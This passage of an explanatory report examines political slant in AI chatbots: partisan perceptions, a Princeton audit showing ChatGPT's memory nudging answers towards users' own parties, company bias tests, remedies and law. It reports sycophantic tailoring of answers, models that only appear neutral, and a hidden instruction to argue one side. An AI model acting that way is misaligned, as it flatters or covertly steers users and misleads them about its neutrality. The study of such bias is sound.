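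On 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. People rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

The strongest part of this evidence is that Democrats as well as Republicans saw a liberal slant. If only Republicans had seen it, the reason could have been suspicion of a technology they already call "woke", a motive Democrats don't have. People might still mistake an accurate statement for a partisan one. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall think this is unlikely to explain their results, because most of their questions were about trade-offs between values, which facts alone can't settle.

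Readers' ratings also miss slant that readers don't notice. People in both parties may not notice what an answer leaves out, and people in the sycophancy experiments thought chatbots that agreed with them were unbiased. A company that trained a model only to look neutral would be tempted to remove true statements that one party dislikes. Perceived slant still matters, because people who distrust a chatbot may stop using it or discount sound answers.

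### The same questions with memory on and off

Most audits use a new account or a developer interface, so the model has almost no information about the person asking. With real users, ChatGPT's memory feature uses earlier conversations to tailor later answers, even if the user never asked it to remember anything.

The Princeton researchers tested how this affects political answers between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterms. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Each person installed a browser extension that sent the researchers' questions through their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Some questions were about the candidates' positions, the effect of tariffs or local election news. Others were requests for advice, such as whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the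 cost of living matters most.

Two AI judges, one made by Anthropic and one by OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to 3 (favours Republicans) without knowing whether memory was on. ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so the researchers used the difference between two memory-off answers as a baseline. As CITP Blog reports:

- The difference between an answer with memory and one without was larger than the baseline by 0.12 SD, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.
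- With memory on, answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's own party.
- The judges found no substantial difference in tone or sources, so the slant seems to come from emphasis.

If answers moved by the same amount for both parties, memory widened the gap between the answers Democrats and Republicans received by 0.20 SD. That is a small effect, far smaller than the shifts that explicit political cues caused in survey answers. A real user's history may contain few clues about their party, and an open-ended answer leaves more room for balance than a forced choice.

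An audit with a blank account could get the average slant right and still miss that memory gives Democrats and Republicans differently slanted answers. Suppose ChatGPT's answers average −0.50 without memory, while Democrats with memory get −0.58 and Republicans −0.42. With equal numbers of each, the average with memory is also −0.50, so the audit's figure would match the overall average but neither party's. If readers' opinions move with the slant, the part that memory adds would push the parties apart rather than move the whole country in one direction. OpenAI writes in *Intellectual freedom by design* that its settings for customising ChatGPT don't change the facts but "tailor how those facts are communicated", which is close to the definition of framing.

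The audit's results are preliminary, its sample is small, and the movement towards the user's party was significant only at the usual threshold (p < 0.05). *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) also quotes a finding that answers with memory differed in structure, including in how they cited government websites, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of any substantial difference in sources. Even with memory off, the model often still has access to the user's name and rough location, so the true effect of personalisation could be larger than the measured one. But a consistent bias in the judges can't explain the main results, because the audit compares answers rated by the same judges.

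### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their models

The two companies use different methods. OpenAI grades free answers, and the scores it published in October 2025 come from about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five run from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On the Mexican border, for instance, one question calls enforcement racist, another calls migration an invasion, and a neutral one asks what role the border plays. A version of GPT-5 gave each answer a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It penalised five faults:

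- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to answer without a valid reason.

GPT-4o scored 0.107 and an older reasoning model, o3, scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Answers to neutral questions were close to objective, while charged questions brought out moderate bias, and charged liberal ones did so most. (Even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.)

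The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That share is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic found that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. If the same share of ChatGPT responses did, at most about 0.17% of those political responses, or one in 600, would show bias. At the overall rate of 0.01%, a chatbot that gave a billion answers a day could give up to 100,000 slanted ones.

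OpenAI's test excludes answers that rely on web search, so it doesn't measure slant from retrieved pages. The grader is also OpenAI's own model, and may well apply the same standard of neutrality as the models it grades. The rule about one-sided coverage should catch omissions, but only when the grader has the information needed to detect them.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts include requests for essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, and the table gives the results as percentages.

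| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | At most 31 |
| Grok 4 | 96 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 89 | At most 31 |
| Llama 4 | 66 | 31 |

The models' ranking differs between columns. Gemini treated the two sides most alike but acknowledged the other side less often than Claude did. The comparison may be unfair to OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt and the other models with theirs. Anthropic notes that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. But Americans of both parties also rated Google's models above OpenAI's, which lends some support to ranking Gemini above GPT-5.

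Newer Claude models score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. If the score is the share of pairs that pass, about 23 pairs failed, compared with 69 for Mythos 5. Most of the improvement came from requests for funny stories with a political message and requests to convince the user of something. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, calls that model slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

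*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic scored the Claude 5.5 models at 99% for even-handedness in October. The site also ran 36 pairs of mirror prompts, and a judge from outside Anthropic passed two of the models on 34 to 36 of them. These test results are encouraging but imprecise, because even a model that passed all 36 could have a true failure rate as high as 8%.

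When failure rates are this low, the choice of grader matters as much as the choice of model. On a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed 92% of the time about whether a pair was even-handed. Human raters agreed only 85% of the time in a similar test, so Anthropic has some reason to prefer models as graders. But the models' 8% disagreement rate is several times the 1.7% of pairs that Mythos 5.1 failed. Two models can also agree and both be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

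Anthropic also acknowledges that the test covers mainly American politics, gives every topic equal weight and scores only one reply to one short prompt. A model could score 99% and still shift towards the user's views over a long conversation, or use unions' preferred terms whenever someone asks what happened in a strike.

### What reduces slant

Few studies have tested whether a remedy for slant changes users' opinions. The most direct evidence is for presenting several views. In the social media experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who used a balanced assistant ended up less favourable to social media than people who used a one-sided assistant, and the difference lasted a few weeks.

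Balance can also mislead, as when Grok-3-mini treated distorted and scholarly accounts of history as equally valid. Giving both sides suits a policy question, such as whether a city should cap rents, much better than a factual one, such as whether a massacre happened.

Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that a short prompt asking for neutrality made the answers seem less left-leaning, especially to Republicans. Polarization Research Lab reports that users were also more satisfied with these answers. The researchers measured how people saw the answers, not whether the answers moved their opinions less. Whoever writes the system prompt can also quickly remove the instruction.

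Post-training for balance should be more durable. Anthropic rewards Claude for traits such as answering so that nobody could tell whether it is conservative or liberal. Claude's test scores suggest that this or something else in its training works, but the tests measure its answers, not their effect on readers. To measure that effect, researchers could give one group an ordinary model's default answers and another group answers from a model trained for balance. If balance halved the 0.14 SD effect that Shu and colleagues measured, the researchers would need about 6,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

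Showing sources helps less than one might expect. Ding and colleagues found that links slightly raise trust although few people check them, so links may make a slanted answer more convincing. In a test by Lai and colleagues, giving the model balanced sources made its answers about territorial disputes more alike across languages but didn't remove the slant.

Changing the training data most directly addresses one likely source of the slant, but it is the least tested remedy. To equalize the number of left-leaning and right-leaning documents in Olmo 3's main collection, developers would have to delete roughly 43% of the left-leaning ones or find much more right-leaning text. Aiming for equal numbers would also assume one definition of neutrality, and the deleted documents might include accurate ones about the climate. Ceron and colleagues think ordinary differences in how developers select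 text may have little effect, because they found the pretraining collections very similar politically. The experiment with Chinese state media suggests that a deliberate change could have a large effect.

Outside audits can show companies and the public where the slant is, though they don't change any answers. Scale is not the main obstacle, since *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes an audit of 151,872 answers and almost 1.6 million citations from seven AI services. But that audit examined accuracy and sources, and an answer can be accurate and well sourced and still be slanted. The Princeton results also give auditors a reason to recruit real users, which is slower and raises privacy questions. (The Princeton participants could read every answer and hide any part of it before sharing it.) *« IA, dis-moi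 pour qui voter »* (Badouard, 2026) reports that French and European regulators are bringing in data specialists to develop new ways of auditing chatbots, with a French presidential election due in April 2027.

### What the law covers

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order covers only government purchases, but companies often sell the same models to the public. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was promoting its political neutrality as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

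The word "intentionally" seems to exclude slant that a model absorbed from its training text. The order's two requirements can also conflict, as the evidence and abstention standards do over the rent cap. Hall, in *AI's Political Architecture*, complained that the administration had given no guidance on what counts as ideological bias, how to measure it, or how to keep the policy from becoming censorship.

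The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers a technique's effects as well as its objectives, so the harm doesn't have to be intended, but unintended slant probably still falls outside it. A model that writes "riot" because most of its training text used that word is not using a purposefully manipulative technique, and a regulator would struggle to show significant harm from a shift of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. A secret instruction to argue for one side, like the one in the eight-week experiment on basic income, is much closer to what the law describes, although the average effect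 in that experiment was even smaller.
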